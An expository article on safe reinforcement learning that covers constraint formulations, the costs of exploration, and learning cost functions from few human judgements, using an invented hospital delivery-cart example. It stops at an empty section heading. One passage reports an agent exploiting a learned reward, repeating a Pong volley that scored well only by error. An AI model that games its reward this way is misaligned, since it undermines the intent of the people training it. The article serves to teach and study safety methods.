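# Safe reinforcement learning when mistakes are costly and human feedback is scarce

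## Why learning by trial is dangerous when errors are costly and human answers are few

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting, observing the results, and shifting its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. It has produced strong players of Go and video games, and engineers also use it to control robots and train language models. The agent learns partly by making mistakes. These are harmless in a game, where it can lose and immediately start again, but a robot that makes mistakes in a hospital corridor could injure a patient.

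Safe reinforcement learning deals with such cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Satisfying them during training is harder, because the agent has to act before it has learned much. Some limits cannot be learned by trial at all. For example, a robot arm that exceeds its torque limit even once may damage its hardware beyond repair.

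For many tasks, nobody can write a formula that separates good behaviour from dangerous behaviour. People have to judge the agent's behaviour instead, and they have time to judge only a small part of it.

### How the agent learns

In an invented example, a hospital wants to use reinforcement learning to train a self-driving cart to carry medicines and linen between wards. One run, from loading bay to ward, takes 200 steps. The hospital plans 20,000 training runs, or 4 million steps. Staff can spare 400 answers about whether the cart is behaving well, or one per 10,000 steps. Untrained, the cart hits something or someone in 1 run out of 100. If that rate never fell, training would cause 200 collisions.

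Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the cart is in some state (its position, its speed, what its sensors register nearby) and takes an action, such as braking or turning left. A new state follows, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the cart receives a reward, a number that is high for a prompt delivery and low for dawdling. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, in practice usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

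J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a separate number, the cost, which measures harm or risk.

To improve, the agent must explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One common method is to choose a random action with some small probability and the apparently best action otherwise. If that probability is 5%, the cart would make about ten random moves in every run, and the probability is the same whether the cart is in an empty corridor or beside a patient on crutches.

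Methods also differ in what they learn from experience. A model-free agent uses the rewards it receives to directly adjust its policy or its estimates of how much reward each action leads to. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action, and can use it to test a plan before acting.

### What people can tell the agent, and what it costs them

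The most widely used form of human feedback is the preference comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers to predict higher reward for preferred clips, and trained the agent on those predictions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as it did with the true reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Each answer took three to five seconds, so 700 took between half an hour and an hour.

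A comparison shows the agent which of two clips is better, but both may be dangerous. A safety label provides the missing information by marking a single action, segment or run as safe or unsafe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses comparisons in place of a reward function and safety labels in place of a cost function, on the grounds that designers find both functions hard to write by hand.

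People can also intervene by blocking an action before it takes effect. This prevents the harm and yields a label, but somebody has to watch continuously. Alternatively, people can demonstrate the task, which gives a much safer start than random behaviour. The protection is only partial. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out that any deviation from the human's behaviour can be unsafe, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic actions the demonstrator never took. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes comparisons as a more efficient use of people's effort than demonstrations, and people can easily recognise some behaviours that they cannot perform.

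A two-second clip would rarely show enough to judge one of the cart's runs. If a nurse needs a minute to watch and judge each run, 400 answers take nearly seven hours of nursing time, and judging all 20,000 runs would take 333 hours.

### How trial and error goes wrong

Saunders and colleagues point out that a model-free agent without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. Until the cart has hit a wheelchair or something similar from behind, it has no data showing that it should keep its distance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly, because any untried action might turn out wonderful or disastrous and the agent cannot predict which.

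A world model reduces the danger of learning by trial. Chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever touched, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model-based agent could likewise learn what is catastrophic by exploring only safe regions. Its predictions about catastrophes such as collisions would be extrapolations, only as accurate as the model.

For one broad class of agents, exploring only rarely does not make the danger negligible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this for asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually performs as well as anything could from its current position. If it stopped trying some course of action, there would be a computable environment, consistent with everything it had seen, in which one more try would earn maximal reward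 for ever. The agent would not be optimal there, so it has to keep trying everything without end. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least q each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or loses all access to the means of doing so, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

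The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. It also applies only to agents with a guarantee covering every computable environment, which a delivery cart does not need. An agent without that guarantee may stop exploring once another try no longer looks worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Their theorem rules out an agent that starts with no outside knowledge, stays intact while learning, and eventually finds the best policy. Even an agent that stops exploring early takes a risk the first time it tries anything, so to avoid a first catastrophe reliably, it needs a source of information other than its own mistakes.

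Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that mistakes have no permanent effects, but a cart that breaks a patient's hip cannot undo the injury. One standard assumption is ergodicity, which means that under a suitable policy the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Other work resets the agent after each episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that catastrophe is impossible in ordinary online learning because the agent and the best policy face the same states regardless of the agent's earlier actions.

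Regret, the usual measure of success, hides the same problem. It measures how much worse the agent has done than a reference policy over the same period, and the typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than time, so that average regret per step tends to zero. If the cart's errors grew as the square root of its steps, it would make 2,000 errors in 4 million steps, an average of 0.0005 per step. That rate would be acceptable if each error only delayed a parcel, but not if an error could be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply scores across steps, where the standard theory adds them. Each score is the step's probability of avoiding catastrophe, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. A cart with a 99.99% chance of completing each run safely has only about a 14% chance of completing 20,000 runs without a collision.

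Human feedback supplies outside information, but a reward learned from a few answers is unreliable in situations those answers didn't cover. Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highest, including behaviour that scores highly only by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they fitted the reward only to comparisons gathered at the start of training, with a computer supplying the answers. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley over and over. They concluded that people have to keep answering while the agent learns. The cart's 400 answers must therefore be spread over the whole of training, with some saved for corridors that it enters late.

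An agent can also return to a dangerous behavior that it had apparently learned to avoid. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the total reward each action leads to and train on a store of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, examples of it shrink to a tiny share of that store. With so few examples to keep the network's estimates for disastrous actions low, further training can raise those estimates, and the agent can start taking those actions again.

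Their demonstration is simple. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with continued training it began always moving right, over the edge. Lipton and colleagues had some success with a separate "fear" model that keeps a lasting record of the states just before each disaster and lowers the value of similar ones. On the hill, agents with this model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the disasters more often did not help. The fear model has to learn from disasters that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first one.

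### Careful agents leave little to label

Harmful errors and scarce human answers would each be manageable alone. The cart could learn from thousands of collisions if they were harmless, and staff could stop most collisions if they could watch every step. Together, each problem makes the other harder to solve, because every improvement in the agent's behaviour leaves fewer examples of the mistakes people most need to label.

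Saunders and colleagues put this into a formula. The human time needed to train an automatic overseer is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the overseer needs. In their simplest case t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four hours. Once the agent had learned to steer clear of the danger, ρ rose to around 100,000. Had they started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of labelling, for a concept as simple as "too close to the bottom of the screen".

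The cart has the same problem. If staff judge 400 whole runs picked at random from an untrained cart, they can expect to see four collisions. Once the collision rate has fallen to 1 in 10,000 runs, a sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including even one.

When safety-critical events are rare, the agent also learns less from unlabelled experience. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analysed the case where only a small share of the data bears on safety. Training uses samples to estimate which way to adjust the policy. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be with informative samples alone, under an independence assumption that Liu and Feng think holds best early in training. They argue that the informative samples must include both crashes and near-misses, where the vehicle recovered,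 because a policy has to learn what works as well as what fails. Including near-misses helps the cart, which will have far more of them than collisions, provided someone can identify them.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyzes the strict form of the combined problem, in which the agent never observes reward or safety, receives only one-bit human answers, and must satisfy the constraints with every policy it runs during training. The paper gives upper bounds on the runs and human answers its algorithm needs. Their leading terms grow as 1/ε⁶ for runs and 1/ε⁸ for answers, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best safe policy. Halving the shortfall multiplies these terms by 64 and 256, respectively. The bound on human answers therefore grows faster than the bound on runs, though a better method may exist.

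### Large penalties and simulators

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that a penalty for accidents must be far larger than 1/p to deter them, where p is the probability of an accident in a run. Suppose ordinary runs receive a reward between −1 and 1, and a run with an accident receives −r. Accidents then lower the average reward by only pr. If a cart collides once in 10,000 runs and the penalty is 1,000, the average drops by 0.1, so a reckless policy that gains 0.2 through quicker deliveries still has the higher average.

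But the variance of the reward grows roughly as pr². With a penalty of 100,000, the reward of a single cart run has a standard deviation of about 1,000. Even an average over all 20,000 runs would typically be off by about 7, while ordinary rewards span a range of only 2. The cart also learns nothing from the penalty until its first accident, which takes 1/p runs on average, or half its training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system.

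The penalty is also hard to tune. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that small penalties produce unsafe behaviour and large ones can slow learning, and proposes that the agent work out a suitable size from its own value estimates. An expert then doesn't have to set the penalty for each new environment, but the agent must still encounter the danger before the penalty can change its behaviour. The agent can also forget what it learned from the penalty. In an Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, agents kept causing catastrophes despite very large penalties.

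Penalties can help, but denser signals work better. The driving agent in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) learned safe policies even with its collision penalty set to zero, because another part of its reward guided it at every step, before any crash. Someone has to supply that guidance, though, and for the cart it would have to come from a source other than the 400 answers.

Simulators are the stronger reply, because simulated collisions hurt nobody. But while a hospital can model its walls and lifts well enough, it is much harder to model a visitor who steps backwards out of a side room. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues judged that simulating humans accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and that safety mattered most in tasks involving humans. Liu and Feng give a reason that better software alone does not remove, which is that dangerous behaviour by other road users may have a probability of around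 one in a million, so a tiny absolute error in modelling it can be fatal. If the simulator makes such behaviour too common, the vehicle learns to be timid, and if it makes it too rare, the vehicle fails without warning. The data needed to correct the simulator are as scarce as the accidents.

It should build the simulator anyway. If simulated practice cut the real collision rate from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000 before the cart reached a ward, the expected number of collisions in training would fall from 200 to 2. The simulator can't be used to determine whether 2 collisions are acceptable.

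### From a requirement to a tested agent

The designers must first decide what counts as a violation and how much risk they will accept, often by setting a fixed limit on expected cost in a constrained Markov decision process (MDP). If they cannwrite the cost down, they must learn it from people and choose which 400 questions to ask. They can then train the agent to maximise reward under that limit. Since a limit on average cost still permits a single bad action, they also need a guard that checks each action before the cart carries it out. Exploration should start from behaviour they already trust and widen gradually, with a person on call for situations the cart has not met. Finally, they have to test the result, which is also difficult because a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 is as hard to measure as it is to learn from.

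## Writing down what counts as safe enough

The hospital has to decide whether two collisions in training are acceptable, and then write its decision as a constraint that an agent can be trained to satisfy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint. The choice of form matters because a cart can satisfy one and badly fail another.

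### A budget for expected cost

The most widely used form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The designer gives each state and action a cost c as well as a reward r, and sets a budget d. The agent then has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected total cost, calculated in the same way as its expected total reward J(π). A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

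Suppose each scuffed wall has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The cart may then scuff one wall in every tenth run, or ten walls in one run and none in the next 99, because the budget limits only the average cost per run. A limit on the average suits harms that are small, frequent and roughly additive, such as wear or wasted energy. Cost also has the same mathematical structure as reward, so methods for estimating one work for the other.

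### A cap on the probability of a bad event

For a catastrophe, the hospital mostly wants to know how likely it is to happen at all. A chance constraint limits that probability:

P(the run contains a catastrophe) ≤ δ.

A cap on the probability of a catastrophe is a special case of the expected-cost budget. Let the cost be 1 at the step where the catastrophe first happens and 0 at every other step. A run's total cost is then 1 if it contains a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a catastrophe. Setting the budget d = δ caps that probability at δ.

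The cost must be counted only once per run. If the cart blocks a fire exit for 30 steps in 1 run out of 1,000, counting a cost of 1 at every blocked step gives an expected cost of 0.03, though the probability of a blocked exit is only 0.001. Wachi and colleagues prove that the expected cost counted step by step is never lower than the probability. A policy that keeps this expected cost under δ therefore meets the cap, but it may be far more cautious than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) avoids the overcount by letting the cost depend on the whole run. Ending the run at the first catastrophe also avoids it.

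The equality also fails when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the end of a 200-step run counts as only 0.13 of a collision. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) omits the discount from its chance constraint because a later threat is often as important as a present one.

Some methods replace the cap with something easier to optimise. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) averages the probability of being safe over the steps of a run, and notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A cart that did something dangerous at exactly one step of every 200-step run would be safe for 99.5% of its steps but would never complete a safe run.

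### An average over the worst runs

A chance constraint also ignores how bad the bad runs are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this by averaging the cost of the worst fraction α of runs. If C is the total cost of a run, the requirement is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α } ≤ d.

The best ν is the cost at which the worst fraction of runs begins, known as the value at risk. The second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed it. Chow and colleagues recommend a chance constraint when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR when rare losses can vary widely in size.

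Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy whose cost is zero in 90 runs and 100 in each of another ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the mean over its worst tenth of runs is 100. When they tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, the cost in the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

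Most of those policies were also over budget on average, so checking the mean would have caught them. The exception was the constrained policy optimisation algorithm. On one task its mean cost was 19, under the budget of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best policies.

A CVaR limit can be unattainable. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on navigation, reward fell towards zero while the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods met the limit and kept their reward. The difference seems to be whether a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. A hospital that chose a CVaR limit would need to check this for its own wards.

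### Limits at every step

Sometimes a single bad action is already too much. A per-step constraint requires

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ at every step t, with probability 1.

The hospital might forbid the cart from going faster than 0.5 metres per second within a metre of a person. Wachi and colleagues note that strict requirements like this usually give more safety and less reward.

A strict budget for a whole run can also be turned into limits on single steps. Wachi and colleagues prove that total cost stays within the budget if and only if no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related rule while the agent is running, setting each step's limit from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context.

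The cart can satisfy the constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Suppose it is travelling at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the cart hasn't touched anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the feasible set, the states from which the policy will keep satisfying it. The hospital has to keep the cart in the feasible set.

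### Rules about whole runs

Some requirements depend on the order of events. For example, a cart that has carried soiled linen must not carry medicines until someone has cleaned it. A limit on the present state cannot express this rule, because whether the cart may carry medicines depends on what happened earlier.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators for time, such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"), to ordinary logic. With W for "until, if that ever happens", the linen rule is

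G(linen → (¬medicine W cleaned)).

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a rule like this to hold with probability at least 1 − p. They consider only safety formulas, which are rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Once the cart has loaded medicines on top of linen residue, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is not a safety formula, because a cart that hasn't delivered the parcel yet might still do so.

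A small automaton can track the relevant history, which here is whether the cart is clean. Adding the automaton's memory to the state turns the rule into a cap on the probability of reaching a forbidden state, which is another expected-cost budget. A shield can also use the automaton to block actions that would break the rule.

### Two carts with the same average cost

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two policies. Policy A scuffs a wall, at a cost of 1, in 1 run out of 10. Policy B hits a person, at a cost of 100, in 1 run out of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per run. Over 20,000 runs, A would scuff a wall about 2,000 times and B would hit a person about 20 times.

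| Requirement | Policy A (scuffs walls) | Policy B (hits people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.1 | 0.1: passes | 0.1: passes |
| Any incident in at most 1% of runs | 10%: fails | 0.1%: passes |
| A person hit in at most 0.01% of runs | 0%: passes | 0.1%: fails |
| Worst 10% of runs average at most 5 | 1: passes | 1: passes |
| Worst 1% of runs average at most 5 | 1: passes | 10: fails |
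| No step costs more than 1 | Passes | Fails |

The expected-cost budget doesn't distinguish between the policies. A cap on incidents of any kind can, but it favours the policy that hits people. The hospital has to specify the event it wants to prevent, either in a chance constraint or in a temporal-logic rule such as "never hit a person".

CVaR depends on how much of the tail it covers. The worst 1% of 20,000 runs is 200 runs. Under B, 20 of those have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average is 10. The worst 10% is 2,000 runs, and the same 20 collisions bring the average to only 1, the same as for A. The worst-tenth measure that Tetteh and Fleming used would therefore not distinguish A from B. For a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs, the tail has to be much narrower than a tenth.

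### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

These requirements all describe a single policy, but training produces a long series of them, π₁, π₂, … π_N. A designer who requires only J_c(π_N) ≤ d has set no limit on what happens before the last one. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead require

J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N.

An agent may perform poorly while it learns, but it must meet the safety requirement in every episode. Among the algorithms Wachi and colleagues survey, those with cumulative budgets are typically designed to be safe only after training converges, while those with per-step limits are typically designed to be safe during training as well.

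Even the stronger condition can allow a lot of harm, because the budget applies afresh to each run. If d allows one collision with a person per 1,000 runs, every policy in training could comply and the cart could still hit 20 people. The hospital might prefer to limit the sum,

J_c(π₁) + J_c(π₂) + … + J_c(π_N) ≤ D.

If the acceptable chance of hitting anyone over all of training is at most 1 in 10, setting D = 0.1 is enough. The average risk per run can then be at most 1 in 200,000.

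Guarantees at that level need a great deal of data. Mestres and colleagues prove that if their algorithm starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. The margin depends on estimation errors, and the number of runs their theorem requires grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. By their formula, estimating a collision probability to within 1 in 10,000, with a 1% chance of failure per update, requires over a billion runs before each update. Fewer may be enough in practice. They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and then ran them on real hardware, though they acknowledge that their experiments did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

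### Being able to go back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety through reversibility. Their example is a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter so low that it could land safely if the engine were switched off. They allow an exploring policy only if there is a return policy π_r such that

P(the agent gets home by following π_r after a recall at time T) ≥ q,

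where q is a safety level chosen by the designer, and the probability takes account of the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities, because a way back may exist without the cart being able to identify it. Suppose the cart knows that one of two corridors leads back to the loading bay and the other ends in a staircase, but has no information about which is which. It then has only an even chance of choosing the route back.

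They also show that a list of safe states and actions is not enough, because an action can be safe when taken once and ruinous when repeated. Deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar idea state by state. Its agent visits a state only after predicting that the state is safe and finding a safe way back from it.

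Wendl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a reset after every episode. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) treats resetting as a requirement separate from safety, with its own probability threshold.

A porter can push the cart back to the loading bay, but that doesn't heal a patient the cart has injured. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, the injury would count as a failure to return only if the "home" state included the patient's health. A successful delivery also changes the ward, so the hospital can't require everything to return to how it was and has to decide which changes must be reversible.

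### Why cost stays apart from reward

A simpler design would subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximise r − λc. Like the accident penalty discussed earlier, the weight λ is hard to choose. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a reward that must trade a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. With a separate budget, the designer states how much harm is acceptable, and the training algorithm can find λ.

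Sometimes no weight on cost singles out the best policy. Suppose a fast corridor gives the cart a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.3, a slow one gives 6 at 0.1, and the budget is 0.2. The best policy takes each corridor half the time, for a reward of 8 and a cost of exactly 0.2. With a weight below 20, the fast corridor scores higher in the weighted sum, but it breaks the budget. With a weight above 20, the slow one scores higher, but it earns less reward than the budget allows. At exactly 20 the two score the same, so the agent has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves the general point with a two-state example. It also concedes that randomised policies are hard to defend where people expect accountability. A hospital might well reject a cart that decides at random whether to take the riskier corridor.

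The disagreement goes back to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising one expected total reward can capture all goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify what the hypothesis implicitly requires of goals. Skalse and Abate show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, when there are several objectives, a single reward can rank all policies correctly only if the ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express "maximise reward once cost is below a threshold", and it typically cannot express "always be able to return to the start" either.

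Skalse and Abate's result depends on requiring the reward function to rank every policy correctly. If the designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to come out best, some reward function will achieve that. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

A single weighted sum of reward and harm is enough when the designer accepts a fixed rate of exchange between the two. A hospital could plausibly decide, for example, how much scuffed paint it would accept to avoid a late parcel.

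### The case against the CMDP

The most serious objection is that limiting average cost can allow rare disasters, as Policy B shows. Defenders can reply that the hospital set up the costs badly, and that B would fail if hitting a person had its own cost and its own limit. Wendl and colleagues choose CMDPs partly because they can include several other definitions of safety. Adding separate costs answers the objection for any disaster the designer can name in advance, but it is less convincing for harms that vary continuously in size, where CVaR fits better. However, Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such risk measures often fall outside the linear structure that makes CMDPs tractable.

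Critics also object that budgets are arbitrary. All the tasks in Tetteh and Fleming's study use a budget of 25 over at most 1,000 steps, although a unit of cost means touching a hazard in some tasks and moving too fast for one step in others. But some budgets have a physical meaning. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Where no such limit exists, a weight would be just as arbitrary and harder to interpret. Hospital managers can compare "one scuff in ten runs" with their human porters' record, but they can't compare "λ = 20" with it.

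A budget also gives the agent no reason to do better than the limit. If the hospital allows one collision in 1,000 runs, and more caution would reduce the reward even slightly, the best policy under the CMDP uses the whole allowance. The hospital should set the budget at a level of harm it would accept even if the cart always used all of it. It can also add a small penalty for harm to the reward, so that the agent still benefits from causing less harm than the budget allows.

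A sensible specification for the cart would combine an expected-cost budget for scuffs, a cap on the total risk of hitting anyone during training, a speed limit near people at every step, and the linen rule. Sensors and records can check all of these. They can't show whether the cart frightened a patient or crowded someone on crutches, so the hospital has to learn that from its staff's 400 answers.

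## Learning a cost function from few human judgements

The hospital's designers can fit a cost model to the staff's answers so that it captures harms no sensor records. The model predicts the cost of each state and action, and the cart then trains on the predicted costs.

### From comparisons to costs

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, apply it to safety. A neural network gives each step a cost, and the step costs of a run τ add up to a total, Ĉ(τ). The probability that a person judges run τ₁ safer than run τ₂ is

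P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If τ₁ has a cost of 0 and τ₂ a cost of 2, a person prefers τ₁ with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. If the costs are equal, the probability is 0.5.

To fit the network, the designers minimise the average loss over all comparisons. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks the safer run and 2.13 if they pick the riskier one.

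The answers also set the scale of the costs. If staff pick the safer run 88% of the time for some kind of pair, the best-fitting gap in cost is 2, and if they pick it 73% of the time, the gap is 1. If staff never made mistakes, a larger gap would always fit their answers slightly better, so we could learn only the order of the runs from their comparisons, not the size of the gaps.

### Why comparisons cannot locate the limit

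Suppose the cost budget is 5 per run. One cost model gives two runs costs of 0 and 2, and another gives them 100 and 102. Both models predict the same answer with the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference. Yet both runs are within budget under the first model and far over it under the second. Adding any constant k to every run's cost changes no comparison:

(Ĉ(τ₂) + k) − (Ĉ(τ₁) + k) = Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁).

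Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rewards in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. Even unlimited comparisons would leave k unknown.

Safety labels supply it. Li and colleagues treat a label as a comparison between the run and an imaginary run that sits exactly on the limit. They set the imaginary run's cost to 0, so

P(τ is safe) = σ(−Ĉ(τ)).

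A run with a cost of −2 then has a 0.88 chance of a "safe" label, and a run with a cost of 2 has a 0.12 chance. Adding 100 to every cost would make the model predict "unsafe" for every run, and each "safe" label would produce a large loss. The limit on expected cost also becomes 0, and runs within it have negative costs. Comparisons remain useful alongside the labels, because a label does not distinguish a run that barely passed from one that passed easily.

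### Spreading one label over 200 steps

If a nurse marks a 200-step run as unsafe because the cart brushed past a patient at step 120, the label doesn't identify the step. Working out which steps were responsible is called credit assignment. It requires comparing many runs, since a harmful action should appear often in unsafe runs and rarely in safe ones.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this idea in a method called RLSF. The method assumes that the budget is known and that each step has a cost of either 0 or 1. People mark a segment as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The natural model multiplies together the probabilities that each step is safe, but the product gets close to zero over many steps. If every step has a 0.95 chance of being safe, the product over 200 steps is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues found that training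 on such products was unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains a classifier on single steps.

Unsafe steps always get the right label this way, but safe steps in the same segment get the wrong one. Suppose a doorway is harmless to pass through but leads to a crowded ward, so the cart passes through it in 30 safe runs and 50 unsafe ones. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that the doorway is safe is 30/80, or 0.375, which is below one half, so RLSF gives the doorway a cost of 1.

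These errors all make the agent more cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct labels and enough data on every state, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The error is guaranteed to disappear only if people label single steps. Whole-run labels worked fairly well on tasks where the agent had to keep within a boundary. In one, an agent trained with about 890 labelled runs earned a reward of 36, compared with 46 for the best agent trained with the true cost. A harder task with small obstacles used single-step labels for 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million steps. A script supplied the labels.

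Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost learned with one simulated robot to train another with a different body. They had left the robot's own motion sensors out of the cost model. On the obstacle task, the second robot's cost was 37, within the budget of 40, and it earned somewhat less reward than when trained with the true cost. A hospital that bought a new model of cart might be able to keep its old labels in the same way.

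Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, drop the assumption of a known budget. They follow the estimated probability that the run is still safe as it goes along, and score each step by the factor by which it changes that probability:

factor at step t = P(safe up to step t) / P(safe up to step t − 1).

The product of the factors is the probability that the whole run is safe, so people need to label only whole runs. If the estimate is 0.9 before the cart brushes past the patient and 0.3 afterwards, that step has a factor of 1/3. The negative logarithm of each factor is an ordinary cost (1.1 for this step) that the agent can add up over a run. No factor can exceed 1, so later good behaviour never makes up for earlier harm. The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, because a close pass may be tolerable early on but not after several others.

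Low and Kumar then require at least 90% of runs to be safe. Safety labels directly measure whether a policy meets this chance constraint. To make training tractable, they limit the average total of the negative logarithms to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Without discounting, this limit is stricter than the chance constraint. For example, brushing past a patient once adds 1.1 to the total, which would use up the allowance for ten runs.

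Low and Kumar's policies kept average cost below the true budget of 25 on all twelve simulated tasks. Reward was often close to that of an agent trained with the true cost, though it was about a fifth lower on one running task. On the eight tasks in their main comparison, the method used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs. A simpler version that learned a separate cost and budget did much worse, with an average cost of 284 on a hopping task. Low and Kumar attribute this to another form of the shift problem, in which adding the same constant to the cost and the budget leaves every predicted label unchanged.

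### Right order, wrong average

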